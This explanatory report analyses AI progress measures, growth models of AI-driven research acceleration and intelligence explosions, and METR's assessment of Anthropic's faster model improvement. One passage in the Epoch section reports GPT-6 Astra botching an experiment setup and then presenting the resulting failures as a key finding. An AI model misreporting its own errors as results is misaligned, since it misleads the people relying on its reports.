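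Average losses per token are also hard to compare because companies use different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. Suppose a model has losses of 0.6 and 0.4 on two neighbouring tokens, an average of 0.5. If a new tokenizer joins them into one token, the loss on that token is 1.0, so the average doubles even though the model predicts the text equally well. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort that part of the curve. But GPT-4o came out in 2024, so this change can't explain a steep fall in 2026.

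Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December. 凤凰网 reports that it falls from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2. An unreleased model from November is at 0.225. These numbers are much lower than OpenAI's because each company uses its own data and units. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) notes that only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

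Anthropic's curve also became steeper, but by less. Its loss fell by 0.029 in the 22 months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mythos Preview, then by 0.013 in the seven months to Fable 5.2, which Anthropic launched in November. The later fall was about 1.4 times as fast, or 2.7 times as fast if the end point is the unreleased November model. The 2.7 figure is too high, because the earlier part of the curve contains only announced models, and an unreleased model gets an earlier date than it would have at launch. Both ratios are based on only a few points.

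### What the loss leaves out

The loss is designed to exclude the effects of everything that happens after pretraining. The AECI scores in Kaplan's article show how large those effects can be. All the AECI scores are on the same scale, unlike the two companies' losses.

| Model | Pretraining loss (company's own scale) | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
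| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's unreleased model of November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The three Sonnet models had almost the same loss, yet the last scored more than ten points higher on the index than the first. OpenAI's o1 scored over 15 points higher than GPT-4o with no visible improvement in loss, because reinforcement learning had taught it to reason at length before answering. Among OpenAI's models of early 2025, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the index.

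A given fall in loss also doesn't raise capability scores by a fixed number of points. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic's loss fell by only 0.002 and the AECI rose by 4.7. Between Fable 5.2 and the unreleased model, the loss fell six times as far and the AECI rose by 6.9. 凤凰网 reports that METR likewise found that the ECI's rise had not sped up nearly as much as the fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026. The sevenfold acceleration is therefore in pretraining, and its effect on what finished models can do is probably much smaller.

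A loss also doesn't show what a model can do. Pachocki connects a loss of about 0.76 with the first groundbreaking results in mathematics and expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. He made the first connection after the results had appeared. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, pointed out in a post that Mowshowitz quotes that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

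The loss can even get worse without making a model less useful. If a model gives a probability of zero to any token that then occurs, its loss is infinite. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z, which would have an infinite loss on any text containing that letter. A developer is unlikely to build such a model by accident, but training on a goal other than predicting the next token might also make the loss misleading. This matters most if companies adopt limits based on the loss, since they would then have a reason to make it look worse.

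### How much models improve at a fixed loss

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much of the recent progress happens outside pretraining. The analysis covers 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion weights. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text written after all the models' training data, adjusted for differences between tokenizers, and fitted the equation

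ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

The coefficient c, which shows how much the index rises each year among models with the same loss, was 6.9 points (interval from 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast as progress at the open frontier (interval from 35% to 75%). Both rates are in ECI points, so their ratio doesn't depend on the size of a point, but uneven spacing along the scale would still affect it.

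The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured the loss on web text instead of code. That makes Ord's concern about code less serious, at least for open models. The equation fits well, with an R² of 0.90, but later models also tend to have lower losses, and with only 19 models it is hard to separate the effect of release date from that of loss.

Ivanov doubts, with good reason, that the 52% carries over to the leading closed models. Developers of open models can distil the outputs of stronger closed ones, which raises their models' scores without lowering the loss of the base model. The sample also contains only reasoning models, so it leaves out the jump from ordinary to reasoning models, such as from GPT-4o to o1. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining at OpenAI hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so almost all the company's progress in those years came from elsewhere. The share probably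 varies a lot between periods, and 52% is best taken as the average for one group of models over 18 months.

### Equal on the index, unequal at work

Epoch has also compared its index with its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks that the staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models have to gather background information and use tools, and Epoch grades the results against a list of requirements that it would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model.

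In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements, which fits their similar places on the ECI. Hong notes that their successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, are at the top of the index. The two are roughly tied there and only three points apart on the AECI, but Fable 5.2 finished 17 points ahead in Epoch's November trial.

Part of the gap may be chance. The October tasks fell into five categories, so a few unusually good or bad results can move the average. A capability index also depends mostly on tests that a computer can grade, while the models had most trouble with work that needs judgment. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced an overcrowded chart despite having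 many examples of Epoch's style. Two models with the same index score can differ widely in how often they make such mistakes.

The percentages don't measure how much of the job AI could take over, because the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every October result if a person had submitted it. They had already removed one task from the test, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step.

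## Mathematical models of AI that speeds up its own development

Capability scales show how fast models have improved so far. Researchers use growth models to study whether progress would keep speeding up or the gains would fade if AI did more of the research. Economists studied this question before coding agents existed. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones looked for conditions under which AI could produce a "singularity", meaning growth without limit in a finite time.

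### Speeding up part of the work

The simplest model, Amdahl's law, has no feedback. If a share p of the original working time becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Suppose AI makes 80% of the work of developing a model ten times faster. That part now takes 8% of the old total and the rest still takes 20%, so development takes 28% of the old time and is about 3.6 times as fast. If the 80% took no time at all, development would still be only five times as fast.

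Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that extra processors do little for a program whose steps have to run in order, as *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower* recounts. By the same argument, automating more kinds of AI research work soon matters more than speeding up the work already automated. If 80% of the work is done ten times faster, the overall speed-up is 3.6. Making that 80% a hundred times faster raises the speed-up only to 4.8, while making 95% of the work ten times faster raises it to 6.9. Amdahl's law assumes a fixed mix of work, but researchers can change the mix.

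### Labour and computing power

A more flexible model treats research as a product of two inputs, people or agents to do the work and chips to run the experiments. Greenblatt's version, published by Redwood Research, is

research progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is labour, including the uplift from AI, C is research compute, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Doubling both inputs doubles the rate of progress. Doubling only labour raises it by 46%. To double progress at fixed compute, labour has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5. Kwa guesses the same figure.

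Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs. If training runs keep growing at their usual pace, algorithmic research has to go 2.5 times as fast to double overall progress. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents for labour and compute, which sum to 1, and considers values as far apart as 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible for labour.

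| Exponent on labour | Labour needed to double research progress | Labour needed to double all AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 3.7 times |
| 0.55 | 3.5 times | 5.3 times |
| 0.3 | 10 times | 21 times |

Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. If that means ten times the fourfold gain in its staff poll, the labour exponent in Greenblatt's equation would have to be only about 0.25. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) applies the same equation to the company's recent record.

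The form of the equation matters too. In Greenblatt's version, enough labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. A stricter version is

research progress ∝ 1 / (0.55/L + 0.45/C)

which is Amdahl's law with labour as the part that gets faster. With four times the labour and fixed compute, the first equation gives 2.1 times the progress and the second gives 1.7. With a hundred times the labour, they give 12.6 and 2.2. Today's uplift is too small to show clearly which is right, and Greenblatt trusts his own form only for increases below about 30 times.

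Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025 to use changes in relative prices to measure how well labour and compute can replace each other. If chips get cheaper compared with researchers and companies respond by spending a larger share of their budgets on chips, the two are good substitutes. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). One problem is that nobody knows whether larger models need larger experiments. If they do, companies may add research chips and still run only as many useful experiments as before.

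Better algorithms can help compensate for a shortage of chips. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that they have historically reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips can run more of them. Whether this is enough again depends on how fast the necessary experiments grow.

### When improvement feeds on itself

To add feedback, let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much a company gets out of a given amount of computing. A theory of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995 suggests the equation

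growth rate of A = k × L^a × A^(−b)

The growth rate is the proportion by which A, the efficiency of the software, rises per year. L is research labour, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent a describes how strongly the growth rate responds to extra labour. It is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent b describes how much harder further improvements become as the software gets better. If both exponents are 0.5, doubling the labour raises the growth rate by 41%, while doubling the efficiency of the software lowers it by 29%.

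As long as people do the research, L grows only when companies hire. Now suppose AI does all of it on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets those chips run twice as many agents, so L grows in proportion to A. Toby Ord works through this step in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Putting A in place of L gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(a − b)

Growth accelerates if a is larger than b and fades if b is larger than a. If they are equal, growth stays exponential.

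If the first doubling of A takes 12 months, with a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, each later doubling takes 19% less time than the one before, and the tenth takes less than two months. If a = 0.5 and b = 0.8 instead, each later doubling takes 23% longer than the one before, and the tenth takes six and a half years.

In the accelerating case, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a little over five years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. Each pass through the loop takes time, since someone or something has to build the better model and put it to work. If that time can't fall towards zero, growth may still be faster than exponential, but it can't reach infinity by a fixed date. The tenth doubling in the example would already have to take less time than pretraining takes for some frontier models.

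Ord also notes that A measures efficiency rather than intelligence, so the model describes a growing number of equally able researchers. More able agents might do better. But if agents have to wait for each other's results, doubling their number may achieve little. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* accounts for this by adding a third quantity to the model, how quickly better technology raises the limit on useful parallel work.

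Besides whether growth accelerates, it matters how much progress speeds up when AI first takes over the research and how far software is from its limits. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Houlden, considers both. If automation made progress five times faster at the start and the pace then halved, progress would still be 2.5 times as fast as before automation.

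### Estimates from past research

The ratio a/b is called the return to research, and the loop accelerates only if this ratio is above 1. Researchers estimate it from periods when people did the research. If A grows at a steady rate while research effort also grows, the extra effort must be only offsetting the increasing difficulty. The return is then the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort. If both triple every year, the return is 1.

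In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) applied several statistical methods to five kinds of software, including SAT solvers, which are programs that look for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions.

| Field | Estimated return to research |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.825 (central estimate) |
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (data efficiency) | 0.46 to 3.67 |
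| SAT solvers | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The ranges are 90% intervals. Only the SAT solver range lies entirely above 1, and the chess figure, which comes from the best data, is below 1. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, summarises the software results as a return of about 1.25. It uses a = 0.4 and b = 0.32, and allows for roughly tenfold uncertainty in b.

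These values are close to the threshold, so the pace of progress would change only moderately in either case. If AI supplied the labour and a was 0.4, a return of 1.25 would raise progress to 1.7 times its initial pace by the time software was a thousand times more efficient. The chess return would slow it to a little over half its initial pace.

The estimates are wide partly because nobody observes A directly. Researchers usually calculate it as the improvement left over after accounting for training compute, so errors in measuring either improvement or compute affect the result. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.5 times a year for small models to ten times a year for the whole development process. If research effort tripled each year, these rates would imply returns of about 0.4 and 2.1.

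Research effort is also hard to measure. Staff counts include people who don't do research, and there are almost no public figures on how much computing power companies use to run research agents. Erdil and colleagues also warn that dividing the two growth rates probably overestimates the return for computer chess by a lot. Data from whole economies are no clearer. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates of the exponent on existing knowledge, equivalent to 1 − b, that range from 0.02 to 1.44. A value above 1 would mean that ideas get easier to find.

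Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. But this analysis, its sequel by Davidson and Houlden, and GATE all rely heavily on the 2024 estimates, so their agreement adds little independent evidence. Ho, who helped produce those estimates, and Whitfill later argued in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the data are weak and the models misspecified. They found the evidence for increasing returns suggestive but highly uncertain.

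Assumptions about compute could also change whether the return is above the threshold. If the return of 1.25 describes a period when researchers and their computing power grew together, it is too high for a future in which only labour grows. With Greenblatt's exponent, the return falls to 0.55 × 1.25, or about 0.69, which is below the threshold, and the loop fades. If better software reduces the compute needed for experiments at the same rate, compute in effect grows too and the return stays at 1.25.

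The benefit of better algorithms may also depend on the size of the training run. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case, in which capability is the training compute T multiplied by the smaller of T and algorithmic quality A. With T at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 multiplies capability by ten, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until the company has more chips. Earlier research found that algorithmic gains have been greater at large scale. That may be because researchers were trying to improve large models, in which case automated researchers could look for gains that need fewer chips.

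### The case for compounding growth

Those who expect compounding growth argue that AI can keep speeding up its own development without rare, brilliant insights. If most progress is incremental, as Anthropic holds, agents can take over nearly all the work that matters. The remaining work would still limit the overall speedup, as Amdahl's law describes, but only after the speedup was already large.

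The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, compares AI research with mathematics. In an essay quoted in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), he argues that both contain many gains that persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields can unlock. In both, AI can practise thousands of times on problems with checkable answers. Models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and by 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

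Patel also says AI already works about ten times as fast as people and can work around the clock. At that rate, one agent does as much work in a week as 42 people working 40 hours each. Replacing each researcher with one such agent would make research 7.8 times as fast under Greenblatt's equation, even without more chips, but only 2.2 times as fast under the stricter one.

The comparison with mathematics is strongest for tasks such as speeding up code, and weaker for new training methods, which are harder to check. Patel has also long argued that models lack basic learning abilities that people have, and concedes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that this limits their productivity. So the optimistic case requires both a high value of *a* and a way to keep experiments from becoming the bottleneck.

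Better models also bring in revenue and investment, which could pay for more chips to develop the next models. Cunningham and colleagues include this feedback loop in their fuller model, but expect it to be slower than the one through software.

### Lambert's argument from friction

Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, agrees that models will become central to AI development but expects progress to look more linear than exponential. Lambert argues that a runaway loop has to keep going without outside help, produce larger gains each time, and lose no efficiency, and that friction undermines all three conditions.

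Part of the friction comes from automating too narrow a part of research. Agents are good at improving a single score, while the best researchers get many ideas to work together in one model. Lambert says that more than 90% of the challenge in post-training is getting the last 1–3% of performance, especially without harming the model's other skills. The version of Qwen3-4B that GPT-5.6 Sol trained fits this, since it beat the official version at calling functions but did far worse at creative writing.

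Cunningham and colleagues show how such a gap could end a period of fast growth. Suppose training depends on two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process eventually needs almost no computing, overall efficiency can at most double. Progress surges, then stalls until AI can also improve the other process.

Lambert also expects more repetition as companies add agents, which means a low value of a. A hundred times as many agents make progress only four times as fast if a is 0.3, compared with 40 times as fast if a is 0.8. No published estimate of a comes from large groups of AI agents doing frontier research, so Lambert could be right even if a has been higher for human researchers.

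Finally, Lambert cites the "complexity brake" proposed by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. Allen's evidence included a fall in patents per person since the nineteenth century. This supports a positive b, which most people who expect compounding growth also accept. The brake stops acceleration only if b is larger than a, and we can't tell from patent counts whether that is true for AI research.

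What Lambert's forecast of a roughly straight line means also depends on the scale used to measure capability. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as e raised to the power of the ECI, so a straight line on the ECI is exponential growth in capability in their model.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how strong the loop is today. Across past models, one extra ECI point has taken about 15% more training compute, so they treat a point as equivalent to about 15% better algorithms. They assume a return to research of 1, so 15% better algorithms make further progress 15% harder. For the loop to sustain itself, each additional point must raise research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

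They then compare this with progress so far. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when any uplift from AI was still hard to detect. If uplift rose to 4 over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff poll suggests, each point increased uplift by about 9%.

Naam's conclusion is more sceptical. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, credits the same model for a chart of the loop's strength and says the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Lower estimates of uplift are enough to produce a gap of that size:

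| Labour uplift over the 16 points | Gain per point | How much stronger the loop must be | The same, if research compute is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (Anthropic's poll) | 9% | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2.5 (Kwa) | 6% | 2.7 times | 4.9 times |
| 1.55 (Greenblatt) | 3% | 5.6 times | 10 times |

The last column uses Greenblatt's labour exponent of 0.55. Naam and people who think the loop is nearly strong enough may therefore disagree largely about how much AI helps researchers today and how much chips limit their progress.

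Naam's other arguments, as Smith summarises them, are that AI automates only short pieces of research, that each gain in capability adds less speed than the last, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing, and that progress shows no sign of accelerating. Smith cites an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas that supports the argument about cost. They found that each unit of progress has become more expensive and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. But they also found that progress had accelerated, which contradicts Naam's last point. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and says "I could well be next".

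The 9% is also an average over more than a year. If AI had hardly helped for the first eight points and uplift then rose to 4 over the next eight, each recent point would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has probably been rising. The threshold is uncertain too. If algorithms improve tenfold a year while research effort triples, the return is 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, so even the 9% average would exceed it.

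In a note on the paper, METR (2026) calls the calibration "very loose" and says its two authors can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least certain how better models affect the rate of algorithmic progress. Companies could measure some of this by randomly giving research teams different amounts of labour and computing power, but that would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version with AI agents in place of people. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

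## Whether capability growth at Anthropic has sped up, and why

Growth models require a figure for how much AI speeds up its own development today. METR looked for one inside Anthropic. In a report published on 5 November 2026, it assessed whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any increase was due to AI. Outsiders can examine some of the evidence about the pace, but very little about the cause.

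### What METR could see and what it could publish

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

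*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it had expected, including benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released. METR did not ask to try those models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's own test results for them.

METR chose its methods and reached its own conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, some intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Publishing this material might not have settled the question, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

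### Whether the models are improving faster

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's index that puts many benchmarks on one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

That interval reflects error in each model's score, but not the choice of models or the shape of the scale. Brinsa reports that when METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19. If the scale exaggerates distances among the most capable models by half, the recent gain equals only about 13 of the old points, and progress is 1.3 times as fast as before. Many of Anthropic's benchmarks are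 also close to saturation, which leaves fewer tests to determine the newest models' scores.

The estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. If recent growth is the same in both analyses, earlier growth must have been about 36% faster with the other developers included. METR gives two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may understate its progress at the time, in which case its growth sped up less than they suggest and 1.4 is more accurate. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' earlier scores overstate their models' capabilities and 1.9 is more accurate for Anthropic.

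A period of slow progress would make later growth look larger, much as understated scores would. Brinsa notes that Anthropic improved relatively slowly for a while before late 2025. A company that has fallen behind can also catch up for a time by adopting methods that others have already found.

Data from unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change in pace. With public models only, the data could fit a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview arrived in April 2026, followed by growth at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made the single jump hard to defend. METR dates an unreleased model from the day most employees could use it, so the fit tracks progress inside the company more closely than launch dates would. The increase from 1.7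 to 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure, so the extra models matter mainly because they continue the steep part of the curve.

All these figures describe "well-specified tasks", which a program or a language model can grade. Progress on other work may be slower. For example, Newsroom America reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's November tests. If reinforcement learning mainly improves skills that are easy to grade, the AECI could rise faster while research judgment improves at the same rate as before.

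Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. They based this on the redacted evidence as well as the index. The public figures alone make some acceleration likely, since every version of the analysis found a speedup, but a speedup of 1.1 times would be too small to matter much. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it probably wasn't looking for confirmation in the data.

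### How much of the increase METR credits to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. Even if the 80% were exact, AI's effect would be uncertain because the total acceleration is uncertain. If progress is 1.3 times as fast as before, AI would be adding about a quarter of the old pace. If it is three times as fast, AI would be adding 1.6 times the old pace.

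The 80% figure refers to October 2026. METR thinks other factors played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute, the simplest alternative explanation, was not the cause.

Hiring may also have contributed, and one Anthropic researcher told METR it was probably the biggest factor. In Greenblatt's equation, doubling the number of researchers, beyond the usual growth, makes research 46% faster, so a hiring surge could explain a good part of the increase. METR had seen the staffing data and still attributed most of the increase to AI, but Anthropic employees disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

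Progress may also have become temporarily easier. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks reinforcement learning produced some of the recent gains without any increase in research effort. A new method often brings large improvements at first, while there are still easy ones to find. If that explains much of the acceleration, the acceleration may fade.

The interviews do show how AI could be responsible. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more. This could plausibly speed up research, but it doesn't show how many of the extra experiments found anything useful. METR also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026)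 reports that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggest AI may soon be able to.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

Cotra worked out how much AI would have to help researchers to double the pace of progress. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

Cotra treats capability as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", improvements in algorithms that let a company get more from the same chips. If growth in training compute has not sped up, the multipliers must grow perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Because both the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

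Cotra assumes that labour and compute matter equally in the research itself, which gives each an exponent of 0.5. Making research 2 to 3 times as fast with no extra compute then requires 4 to 9 times as much labour, because the speedup has to be squared. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour, it requires about 3.5 to 7.4 times as much.

Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Suppose algorithmic efficiency and research effort both used to triple each year. At double the pace, efficiency grows ninefold in a year. If the return to research stays at 1, effort also has to grow ninefold, and AI has to supply the additional factor of three. If labour and compute have equal exponents and compute stays on its old path, the labour uplift has to grow ninefold over a year, or threefold over six months. An uplift that starts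 at 4 would then have to reach 12 after six months and 36 after a year.

These figures make Cotra's estimate of about 10 for today plausible if the AI-driven acceleration began several months ago, but they also show that the estimate depends heavily on the starting date.

Anthropic's staff reported the 12-fold uplift in informal Slack polls, voting with emoji reactions, and METR treated this as very loose evidence. In a May review of an earlier survey of Anthropic staff, METR (2026) had already objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing. The staff's figure of 12 is therefore weak support for Cotra's estimate of 10, especially since a different assumption about chips would lower that estimate considerably.

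### Whether research compute deserves part of the credit

Cotra's calculation assumes that research compute kept growing at its old rate. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to increase it faster. If AI lets researchers prepare twice as many experiments, the chips to run them become more valuable, so a sensible company moves more chips into research. METR publicly ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is different from research compute.

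Let K be the labour uplift from AI, and suppose research compute rises by a factor of K^m above its old trend. Greenblatt's equation then gives

research speed-up = K^0.55 × (K^m)^0.45 = K^(0.55 + 0.45m)

If m is 0, compute stays on trend and AI gets all the credit. If m is 1, compute rises as much as labour. AI's share, measured on a logarithmic scale so that the two factors add up, is

0.55 / (0.55 + 0.45m)

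The table applies this to a research speed-up of 2.5 times, the amount needed to double overall progress under Greenblatt's assumptions. The uplift column assumes that only labour and compute contributed. The last column attributes a fifth of the acceleration to other causes, consistent with METR's 80% figure.

| Research compute relative to old trend | Labour uplift needed | AI's share | AI's share if a fifth has other causes |
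|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time (no extra) | 5.3 times | 100% | 80% |
| 1.5 times | 3.8 times | 80% | 64% |
| 1.8 times | 3.3 times | 71% | 57% |
| 2.5 times | 2.5 times | 55% | 44% |

The first row matches METR's guess. The bottom row matches Tadepalli's result as reported in an AI-written summary. That summary, Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), gives the split as 44% for AI, 36% for research compute and 20% unexplained.

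Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, not from purchase records. The full adjustment also assumes that each extra chip costs the same as the last. In practice, Anthropic has to buy scarce chips or divert them from training and customers. If the cost of the next chip rises 2.5-fold each time research compute doubles, m falls to about 0.3 and AI's share rises to 80% before any allowance for other causes. Tadepalli accepts that costs probably rise, but notes that if labour and compute are hard to substitute for each other, AI's share stays below 75% even with a fourfold rise. In that case, extra chips are worth buying at a higher price because faster researchers can do little without them.

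In METR's interviews, one researcher said they were limited only by ideas and compute, no longer by code. Another said people can "spam 10 ideas" and see what works. Both remarks are consistent with researchers wanting more compute, but neither shows how much the company added.

AI's share also depends on the exponents. With the full adjustment, its share before other causes equals the exponent on labour, so it would be 70% at 0.7 and 30% at 0.3. Tadepalli cites Epoch AI's estimates that companies spend less on staff than on research compute. If they spend on each in proportion to its contribution, the labour exponent is below 0.55 and AI's share is lower still.

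Part of this dispute is about how to count AI's contribution. In the bottom row of the table, labour and compute both rise 2.5 times. If Anthropic had bought the chips but had no AI help, research would have been 1.5 times as fast, so removing AI loses about 66% of the gain. With AI help but no extra chips, research would have been 1.66 times as fast, so removing the chips loses 56%. The two losses add up to more than 100% because each input makes the other more useful. If Anthropic bought the chips only because AI made them worth buying, removing AI would lose the whole gain. Tadepalli suggests METR may have counted it this way, which would make its 80% compatible with a large increase in research compute.

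If extra chips caused much of the speed-up, limiting research compute would slow progress more than METR's headline result suggests. The uplift that Cotra infers would also be smaller, because when compute rises in step with labour, an initial uplift of only 2 to 3 times is enough to speed up research by 2 to 3 times.

Whether research compute also accelerated affects what we can infer about bottlenecks from the episode. Davidson argues that extra labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without a shortage of compute getting in the way, which rules out the strictest bottleneck models. This assumes that only labour growth has accelerated. If research compute accelerated too, Anthropic has not yet tested how much extra labour alone can speed up progress. METR expects no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months, but that could be because Anthropic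 will be able to buy more.

### The redactions and the share sale

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason, that the details could help competitors, is credible, but the redactions also prevent outsiders from testing the 80% figure. Brinsa objects that the public got the verdict without the evidence. Mowshowitz would have accepted the redactions as a condition of getting any assessment, but wants Congress to obtain the full version, by subpoena if necessary.

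An earlier disclosure shows why the missing detail matters. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below 2, with a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration overall. The public wording was consistent with a figure slightly under 2, but readers couldn't tell from it how close the figure was.

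Midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR needs companies' consent for this kind of work and acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

The assessment came out in the month Anthropic planned to go public, as Chan and Huamani point out. A finding that its models are improving twice as fast could attract investors, but it could also make them worry about regulation. In its share prospectus, Anthropic had warned that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The timing means that Anthropic had a large financial interest in the result while it controlled which evidence investors could read. It is not evidence that METR changed its findings, and METR had no payment at stake.

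### What data would settle the cause

The most useful addition would be a monthly record of research compute since early 2024, counted separately from final training runs and serving customers. It would show which row of the table is most accurate. The one-week snapshot Anthropic published can't show whether research got more compute when progress sped up.

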